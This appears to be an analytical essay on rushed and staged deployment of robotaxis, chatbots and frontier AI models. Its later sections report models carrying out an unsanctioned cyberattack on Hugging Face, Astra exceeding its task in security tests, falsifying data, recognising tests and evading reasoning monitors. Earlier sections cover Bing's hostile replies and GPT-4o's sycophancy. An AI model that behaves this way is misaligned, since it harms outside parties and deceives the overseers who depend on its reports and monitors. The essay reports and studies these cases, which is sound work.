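In September 2025 a Waymo taxi in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The Austin school district then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses that term, five of them after Waymo said it had updated the software. In December Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars to fix the fault with a software update. The NTSB also began investigating in January 2026. That month a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing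 minor injuries, and NHTSA investigated that too. Waymo had issued earlier recalls after its cars hit a towed pickup truck, a telephone pole, and gates and chains across roads.

Waymo can correct every car at once, which an employer of human drivers can't do. But its cars also share the same mistakes, and the cases in Austin after the update show that a first correction may fail. Passing buses is still dangerous after dozens of encounters without a crash, because on rare occasions a child runs out.

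Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after nearly two years of trips with employees. On 17 November 2026, California ordered Waymo's cars off the state's freeways. The DMV called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo linked the order to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). It then suspended freeway rides in every city. Three weeks earlier, it had added nearly 250 square miles to its service area in a single week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

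Long preparation did not prevent either problem, but Waymo could stop using freeways and keep serving city streets because it had added freeways as a separate stage.

### Was it patience?

The comparison with Uber supports the view that Waymo succeeded because it was patient, since Uber removed its second operator while its software still could not handle a person crossing the road. The comparison with Cruise is less clear. By October 2023 Cruise had driven more than five million miles without a driver and Waymo about seven million, so Waymo's experiment was not the smaller one. Cruise had taken less time to get to that point, starting four years later and in a more difficult city.

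Money is another possible explanation. Waymo raised $5.6 billion from Alphabet and other investors in October 2024, less than two months before GM gave up on Cruise. But Cruise was not short of money when it expanded, and GM's forecast that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030 may have encouraged it to hurry. Waymo could afford to be patient because its parent was wealthy, so the effects of money and patience are hard to separate.

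Uber's car in Tempe had a laser sensor, eight radars and eleven cameras, and it detected the pedestrian in plenty of time, so the quality of its sensors explains little about the crash. Sensor placement mattered more in the Cruise crash, where the car's lasers stopped detecting the pedestrian just before the impact, though a camera still showed her legs.

Luck played a part in Cruise's crash, which began with another driver's mistake. If such crashes happen once in five million miles, as Cruise's record might suggest, Waymo would have had about a one-in-four chance of driving seven million miles without one. In 2023, luck could easily have explained why Cruise had such a crash and Waymo didn't, but it can't explain Waymo's injury record over the 220 million miles it had driven by March 2026.

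Cruise was also responsible for what it told regulators, and Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a self-inflicted wound. A full account might not have saved Cruise's permits, since the DMV also thought its cars unsafe, but Cruise would not have been accused of misleading officials. Waymo's longer preparation helps to explain why its cars improved, but Cruise's collapse owed at least as much to its lack of candour as to inadequate preparation.

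### The cost of waiting

If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, more people will die in crashes if the cars are kept off the road. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that releasing cars when they were only 10 per cent safer than the average driver, rather than waiting until they were nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of American lives over several decades.

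About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If self-driving cars that were 80 per cent safer did a tenth of the driving, they would prevent 3,200 deaths a year (40,000 × 0.1 × 0.8), so each year's delay in reaching that point would mean 3,200 more deaths. If they were only 10 per cent safer, each year's delay would mean 400 more.

The argument can justify releasing a car that is slightly worse than a human driver, if developers need experience on real roads to improve it. A car 20 per cent more dangerous than average, doing one-thousandth of the country's driving, would cause about eight extra deaths a year. If that experience brought the much safer car forward by a year, the early release would save far more people than it killed. But those eight people would not have agreed to the exchange, and the developer might learn just as much from a smaller fleet.

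A developer also has to know how safe its car is. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have about one crash causing serious injury or death every 4.6 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash before its developer could be 95 per cent confident that it was safer than human drivers. Neither Cruise nor Waymo had driven that far by August 2023. Minor injuries are much more common, so a developer can gather evidence about them sooner, but they are an imperfect guide to the worst crashes.

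Haste can also cause delay. Suppose a developer can launch a year earlier by skipping a safeguard, but this creates a one-in-four chance of a crash that halts the service for four years. On average, the developer loses as much time as it gains. Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service, which ended any chance of the service saving lives later.

The case against delay is now strongest for Waymo's driving on ordinary city streets. Waymo estimates that its fleet prevents one crash causing serious injury or death every eight days. If a city kept out a fleet that would have driven 200,000 miles a week, a year's delay would mean about two more such crashes and about 33 more crashes with any injury, provided the cars performed as well there as elsewhere. The same calculation can't show whether California's freeway ban causes or prevents deaths, because the benchmark excludes freeways.

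## Chatbots released under competition: Bing, GPT-4o and Grok

American companies could release chatbots, programs that answer typed questions in conversational language, without the kind of state permit that Cruise and Waymo needed to charge for driverless rides. The San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it quickly became one of the most popular products on the internet. Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI soon released their own chatbots, and each company decided for itself when its product was ready.

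### Bing chat, February 2023

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023, using a model from OpenAI, in which it had invested heavily. Google handled about nine in ten searches, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know "that we made them dance". Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* describes the release as a "limited preview", but testers in more than 169 countries used it.

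Within days, users were posting conversations in which the chatbot's replies were hostile. Someone who asked about cinema times got replies that repeatedly gave the wrong year, 2022, and criticised the user's behaviour. A student who had published the chatbot's hidden instructions received threats from it. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, chatted with it for two hours and eventually received declarations of love and advice to leave his wife.

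A chatbot's model normally continues the conversation so far, so an odd or angry exchange can lead to more odd or angry replies. Microsoft explained that very long sessions can confuse the model about which questions it is answering, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior*. Digital Trends' *Microsoft responds to ChatGPT Bing's first week of trial by fire* reports that this usually happened after 15 or more questions.

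On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft capped conversations at five questions. A few days later, it raised the cap to six and said it intended to raise it further.

Microsoft did not test Bing in long conversations before release, although it says it used "state-of-the-art methods" to find and reduce harms (Microsoft, 2023). A tester can ask 15 questions in under an hour, and the result could have led Microsoft to impose its cap on conversation length from the first day.

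Microsoft also had a warning. It had tested earlier versions of the chatbot in India under the name Sydney, and in November 2022 a user there complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot was rude. The user quoted replies in which the chatbot said it was useless to report it to anyone. It is unclear whether anyone responsible for the launch read the complaint.

Google rushed to respond, announcing its own chatbot, Bard, the day before Microsoft's event. In an accompanying advertisement, Bard said the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, but a telescope in Chile had taken one in 2004. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value on the day the press reported the mistake. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March, calling it an experiment. In April, Bloomberg reported that employees testing Bard had complained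 that it gave dangerous advice, including on how to land a plane, and that a manager had overruled a risk assessment that found Bard was not ready.

### The launch of GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that employees had complained that OpenAI squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date. One said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff.

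That September, The Wall Street Journal reported that safety staff had worked 20-hour days without time to check their results, and that an analysis after the launch found the model too persuasive by OpenAI's own standards. The assessment OpenAI published in August had rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as medium, and its rules allowed it to release models with that rating. Both newspapers relied largely on unnamed sources, and neither reported that OpenAI had left out a whole category of tests. But OpenAI could have rechecked the results, and if the Journal is right, doing so could have changed the decision to release the model.

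More time for those tests would probably not have prevented GPT-4o's best-known fault, which was how it responded to people who confided in it. The tests covered dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

### The flattering update, April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and agree with almost anything they wrote. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations, and received lines celebrating hunger.

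OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please people at the expense of truth or their interests. During training, OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to reward agreement, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

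OpenAI then reviewed the update before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some thought it "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI chose to rely on favourable numbers rather than a few people's unease, which it described as "subjective flags". It later called this the wrong decision.

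The trial's results were weaker evidence than they appeared, because OpenAI judged the trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just used to train the update. A model trained on approval ratings will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good. A larger trial would have had the same flaw and made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

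OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy. Its staff had discussed the risk for some time, its written rules for the model discouraged sycophancy, and it had researchers working on related problems. But the safety tests that could block a launch mostly dealt with malicious users, while tests for other misbehaviour, such as deception, served mainly to track progress.

The April update was therefore rushed, although OpenAI didn't mention a competitor or a deadline in its account. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it didn't announce this one in advance because it expected the changes to be minor. Routine may have contributed as much to the harm as competition did. Users would have lost very little by waiting, because they already had the previous version.

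OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, complaints and internal evidence had led it to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about a day. It promised to let concerns about behaviour block future launches even when user trials looked good, to add a test for sycophancy, and in some cases to try new versions on volunteers first.

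### What the lawsuits allege

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI. Seven more suits followed on 6 November. In one of them, described in McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the family of Zane Shamblin, 23, blames GPT-4o for his mental illness and suicide. Plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing, according to eDiscovery Today's *Case that Will Rewrite AI* (2026).

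The April update cannot have caused either death, because Raine died two weeks before it came out and Shamblin died about three months after OpenAI withdrew it. The families argue that GPT-4o was dangerous even in the version OpenAI went back to.

In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve product liability cases against OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases in the plaintiffs' motion were wrongful death claims. By December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

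The families' cases depend heavily on whether ChatGPT counts as a product or a service. Makers of defective products can be liable even if they were careful, and the families argue that design choices, such as making ChatGPT emotionally intimate, are defects. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from those stricter rules. It denies causing Raine's death and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

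In a separate federal case, a judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). The ruling concerned the suit's overlap with the state cases and, like the order that grouped the California suits, did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused a death.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026, four months after Florida's. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, but also of moving from one release to the next with too little testing. OpenAI itself has admitted only that it released one flattering update without testing it for flattery, after some of its own testers had noticed that something was wrong.

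### Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

xAI's chatbot, Grok, has an account on the social network X, so its mistakes can appear in public as soon as it makes them. In May 2025 it began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions and promised that nobody would be able to change them again without review.

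Two months later xAI itself changed the instructions. The new wording encouraged Grok to offend people who were "politically correct" and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". X users noticed at once, and xAI deleted many of the posts and removed the instructions. It later said that the faulty version had been active for 16 hours and had led Grok to repeat extremist views from other people's posts. A Turkish court ordered some of Grok's content blocked for insulting the country's president, and Poland's government said it would ask the European Commission to investigate.

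xAI could have tried the new instructions privately on a few hundred hostile posts from X. That would have taken hours, and after May it had every reason to do it. The company presented its next model, Grok 4, on 9 July, in a market where OpenAI was preparing GPT-5. The timing suggests a busy week, but doesn't show that the launch caused the mistake.

### Grok's sexualised images, winter 2025–26

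On 29 December 2025, X released a feature that let users alter real photographs with Grok, according to Newswav. Users began asking Grok to undress women and children or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. Requests surged after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini.

Two separate analyses give the best counts. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. They used two AI models to examine 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified a random sample of 20,000 images.

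| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December–8 January | 29 December–8 January |
| Who was counted | Women | Men, women and children |
| Share sexualised | At least 41% | About 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | Just over 3 million |

The campaign group's definition was broad and included swimwear. Neither total is limited to images made without consent, since some people, like Musk, were happy to see pictures of themselves. But even the lower estimate comes to about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. The estimate for children is less precise. The group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which implies about 23,000 in all, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 allowing for sampling error.

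X limited Grok's image generation to paying users on 8 January (Newswav says the 9th). The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that non-paying users could still edit images and digitally undress people. On 14 January X added limits on undressing real people. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's public account then mostly ignored requests to show people in bikinis but still showed them in leotards. They also found that the limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could continue in private.

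Grok lacked a safeguard against undressing people in photographs. xAI had good reason to expect that people would try it. Websites for making fake nudes had existed for years, and in August 2025 The Verge had reported that Grok's video tool produced topless clips of Taylor Swift. It is unclear whether xAI skipped a test or knew the result and released the feature anyway, because neither X nor xAI answered the newspaper's questions. The feature's commercial appeal is clearer than any deadline. During the surge, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

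Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the European Commission began formal proceedings against X. Women whose photographs Grok altered are suing xAI in California, where a judge refused to pause their proposed class action or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

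The EU also changed its AI Act, which from 2 December 2026 prohibits using AI to make child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Companies may not put an AI system on the market without adequate safeguards against these images, such as a way to detect abuse (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). xAI did not have such safeguards ready before release.

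Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI nudification tools is lagging. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper way to enforce it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) found that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites.

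### Testing time in 2025 and 2026

The strongest report of shorter testing concerns OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company now gave staff and outside testers days to examine a new model, instead of months as it once had. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one recalled that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI released that April. METR, an independent group that measures what AI models can do, wrote that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time".

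OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests. That is a partly fair answer, because a company loses nothing by running the same checks faster. But automated tests find only the problems somebody has thought to look for, so they would not replace a tester who spends two months trying things, or one who thinks a model feels slightly off.

Much of the public evidence about other developers in 2025 concerns late safety documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, about three weeks before publishing a safety document for it, and xAI released Grok 4 in July and its safety document in August. A late document doesn't show that the tests were late or short, but it does prevent outsiders from checking.

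The main new evidence on testing time in 2026 is the states' accusation against OpenAI, which no court has yet ruled on. Iowa has added a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Together, the reports make it likely that OpenAI cut its testing time sharply between 2023 and 2025, but they can't show whether the whole industry did the same.

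### Did public release help?

The companies can argue that they could fix these faults because millions of users found them within days. Microsoft (2023) called learning from a public preview "critical to our success", and OpenAI wrote that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems. Gans's model supports this argument up to a point, since faster release is better in the model when people learn mainly by using a product and can easily withdraw it.

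| Release | Time from release to fix | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Bing chat | 10 days to the cap | Shorter conversations for everyone |
| GPT-4o update | 3 days to new instructions, about 5 to full withdrawal | The earlier GPT-4o, now the subject of lawsuits |
| Grok's posts | 16 hours | Copies and screenshots |
| Grok's image editing | 10 days to the first limit, 16 to the limits on undressing | Copies of the images, and private use of the app |

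Public use did teach the companies things that would have been hard to learn in a laboratory. Testing the model alone, for example, could not have shown OpenAI how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The company says this was one of its biggest lessons from April 2025, and that such use had been less common a year before.

The companies could have found these faults without releasing their chatbots to millions of people. A user in India had already reported Bing's rudeness, OpenAI's own testers had sensed a problem with the update, and xAI could have learned from the May incident and years of fake nudes. The companies needed to act on what a few people already knew, and a short delay would have done them and their users little harm. Nobody needed these releases as urgently as people in 2020 needed a vaccine.

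A quick fix also helps less when the harm is permanent. Bing's strange conversations seem to have done little lasting damage, and Microsoft's quick cap on their length was a reasonable remedy. Switching off Grok's image editing could not help X retrieve pictures that other people had saved.

Users are also much better at finding some faults than others. They post screenshots of absurd or shocking replies, so the company hears about those within hours. A person who is slowly becoming dependent on a chatbot has no reason to complain, and may give every answer a thumbs-up. Focal News reports that the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who killed himself in April 2026, had never worried about his son's use of ChatGPT. His claim that ChatGPT contributed to the death is unproven, but if he is right, OpenAI would not have learned of the danger in time from user ratings or a public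 outcry.

The volunteer trials OpenAI promised could catch more of the obvious faults before general release. They may be less effective at catching subtle ones, because people who volunteer to try new software are probably not typical of those who turn to a chatbot in distress.

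## AI models held back or released in stages: from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and took nine months to release it in full, though it was much weaker than any of these chatbots. The model could only continue a piece of text, but it did so well enough to turn two sentences about English-speaking unicorns into a plausible news story. OpenAI feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it first published only the smallest of four versions.

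The four versions of GPT-2 had 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI released them in February, May, August and November. Between releases, it watched online forums for signs of misuse and gave early access to larger versions to some outside researchers, who studied how convincing the text was, whether extremists could adapt the model, and how easily software could tell its writing from a person's.

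By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, though researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the largest version's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. Cornell researchers asked readers to rate the text's credibility out of 10, and the average rose from 6.07 for the second version to 6.72 for the third and 6.91 for the largest. The last increase was small, so once the third version was public, holding back the largest gave little extra protection. Two recent graduates of Brown University had already posted their own copy of the largest version in August, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

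Many researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Headlines called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, while most academics who wanted to study the full version couldn't get it. The accusation is partly plausible, because GPT-2 never led to the surge of fake news that people feared. But nobody could be sure of that in February, and a company that wanted only headlines had little reason to spend nine months collecting evidence that made its model look less dangerous.

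### The case for releasing early and often

Anyone could download GPT-2 and keep it, so OpenAI could not take back any of the four releases. In 2020 OpenAI kept the next model, GPT-3, on its own computers and let customers use it over the internet. This meant OpenAI could watch for abuse, cut off users and alter the model.

OpenAI came to treat early release as a safety measure and called this approach iterative deployment. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that a gradual transition gives people, institutions and governments time to understand AI, adapt to it and write rules. If a company developed its models in secret for years, everyone would have to adjust to a huge jump at once.

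In March 2025 OpenAI said its caution over GPT-2 came from an older view that the most powerful AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later left the company, replied that the release had already been iterative, with lessons shared at each step. He worried that OpenAI would now keep releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

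Brundage was right about the history. Both approaches release models step by step, but in 2019 OpenAI waited for evidence before taking the next step. The later doctrine works well if each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last and people have time to adapt before the next one, but badly for a model that could do serious damage in its first weeks. In 2026 OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, each concluded that it had built such a model.

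### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company did not plan to make generally available. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times.

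Anthropic expected other companies to build similar models soon, so it gave defenders early access to let them repair flaws that attackers could use to break in. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, received access, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use. It also gave $4 million to groups working on the security of open-source software, which is code that anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of this code.

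Anthropic also planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model before releasing anything like Mythos to the public. The independent developer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). The security expert Bruce Schneier echoed GPT-2's critics, calling Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denying that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

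### Did defenders use the head start?

Anthropic itself scanned open-source projects with Mythos and other models, and it publishes running totals. The May figures below for flaws reported and patched come from a copy of its dashboard posted by Openwall (2026), a security site. The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
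| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number without a known patch roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

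These figures probably make the backlog look worse than it is. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it or decide that a report isn't worth acting on. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that severe.

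Part of the delay occurs before maintainers hear about a flaw. By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 6,009, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the reviewed findings to maintainers. Other people had already reported some of the rest, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many others. It also sent maintainers 3,225 findings that no outside firm had checked.

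The number of fixes is disputed. Garrity's employer, the security company VulnCheck, counted only 217 in the detailed ledger that Anthropic publishes beside its dashboard (VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026)). It found only 15 new ones since September, while the dashboard's total had risen by about 200. One possible reason for the gap is that the ledger includes a flaw's details only after the period for private repair has ended. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticisms against Anthropic's figures and concluded that only some are justified. Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched only one in eight reported flaws.

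The partners seem to have done much better. Anthropic's May progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), said the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. Cornelißen points out that outsiders can't count most of the partners' repairs, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may patch their own products quietly.

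According to the same progress report, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source maintainers are known to have patched less than a third as many in seven months of Glasswing. The businesses' flaws may have been easier to fix, but Anthropic thinks the main reason for the difference is that businesses were repairing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

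Organisations with their own engineers therefore made the best use of the head start. Open-source projects were short of people to check and repair flaws, rather than ways to find them. Anthropic's $4 million in donations addressed that shortage more directly than its $100 million of free use.

### The government steps in

In June 2026 the US government began to restrict releases too. A new executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers regained access only on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare,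 2026) reports that the US now has something close to a licensing system, without a licensing law.

Government orders address one weakness of voluntary restraint, because a company can't simply ignore an export-control order to keep up with a competitor. But Fortune (2026) reports that the framework's details are not public. A developer can't prepare for a standard it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials restrict or restore access to a model because of new evidence. Some economists recommend that regulators raise or lower a cap on a technology's scale as information arrives, but those regulators would also need to be clear about what information counts.

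Withdrawing a model that people already use is also more disruptive than delaying its release. Customers who had built their work around the two Anthropic models lost access to them for 19 days.

### A deployment with no customers

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person directed the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that OpenAI learned of it only a week later. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had never released and has since deactivated.

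Internal use counts as deployment because the unreleased model helped to harm another business even though no customer had access to it. Staged release normally starts with a developer's own staff because they seem the safest group, but in this case the internal stage had weaker protection than the public one. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards for its tests. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack.

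OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) admits that its monitoring had not covered all the training and internal use in which models could use software tools. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. It then required monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol could use such tools. Staff are expected to stop the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers.

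### Four weeks to prepare GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had another model in development, Astra, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 7 August OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that new tests meant the company could not rule out "critical" ability in cyberattacks. Critical is the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of rules it first published in 2023. A model reaches that level if it can do either of these things:

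- Find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
- Plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and slowed the model's development. Constantin thought this might be the first time a leading AI company had slowed down because of what its own model could do. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, Axios, 2026).

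OpenAI had decided years earlier what kind of result should slow it down, which the planners of the 1976 swine flu programme never did. It also acted while the result was still uncertain. By 1 September it had more evidence and classed Astra as critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one test in which the model spent 29 hours finding flaws in a web browser and building an attack from them. Experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to break into the official version.

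OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The table lists the main protections OpenAI described in the system card and in its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI doesn't date every change, and some began after the July attack.

| Protection | What OpenAI reported | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Secure research systems | Stronger isolation, encrypted copies of the model and monitoring of all internal use with tools | Protects against escape or theft, not misuse by customers |
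| Tests before internal use | Astra models had to pass tests of their behaviour, then begin with restricted use | Models may behave differently when a situation looks like a test |
| Training to refuse | Refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests designed to trick it, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Let 8.5% through before other safeguards |
| Monitoring of customers' use | Software reads the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task | May act too late, and does not cover every interface |
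| Restricted cyber functions | Completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a sample attack, or 92% for approved defenders | OpenAI decides whom to approve |

OpenAI staged the release mainly by limiting what Astra could be used for. A few organisations got Astra first, but OpenAI planned to give it to paying ChatGPT customers within days (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). A few days is too short to learn much from the first group. OpenAI meant to keep the limits on cyber work for longer, and to give approved defenders more access as it gained confidence in its safeguards.

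### What outsiders could check

Several outside groups tested Astra before its release, and the system card summarises their findings:

- **Irregular**, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 problems involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. It saw no successful attack on a fully protected target.
- **The UK AI Security Institute**, a government body, gave Astra difficult security exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra attacked outside software projects that were not part of the exercise.
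- **Apollo Research**, which tests models for deception, had three days. In one exercise Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol did so in 36 of 100.

OpenAI gave its models very hard security problems and planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. Sol attacked the target in 55 per cent of runs and Astra in none. In the UK institute's test, however, Astra went beyond its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's test was therefore a poor guide to how it would behave in a similar situation.

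Both results are hard to interpret, because Astra often wrote in its reasoning that the situation might be a test. The UK institute could not tell whether the model would attack real projects, and was still running experiments to find out. Apollo found remarks about possible testing in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how long the model was set to reason. Because of these remarks and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured were not substantial evidence either way.

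Apollo could feasibly have tested for longer, and the UK AI Security Institute could have finished its experiments before the release. The release fits the definition of a rushed deployment if the results of either could have changed OpenAI's decision. That is uncertain, because OpenAI already knew about the simulated attacks when it released the model. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain more fully what its own tests could not establish. The institute published its account of the simulated attacks on 28 September, when the model was already in wide use.

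OpenAI also relied heavily on monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, though it knew this safeguard was getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning, and can sometimes evade the monitors when testers instruct it to. OpenAI went ahead because Astra broke fewer rules than Sol in its tests. That is a reasonable argument, but it depends on tests that Astra often seemed to recognise as tests.

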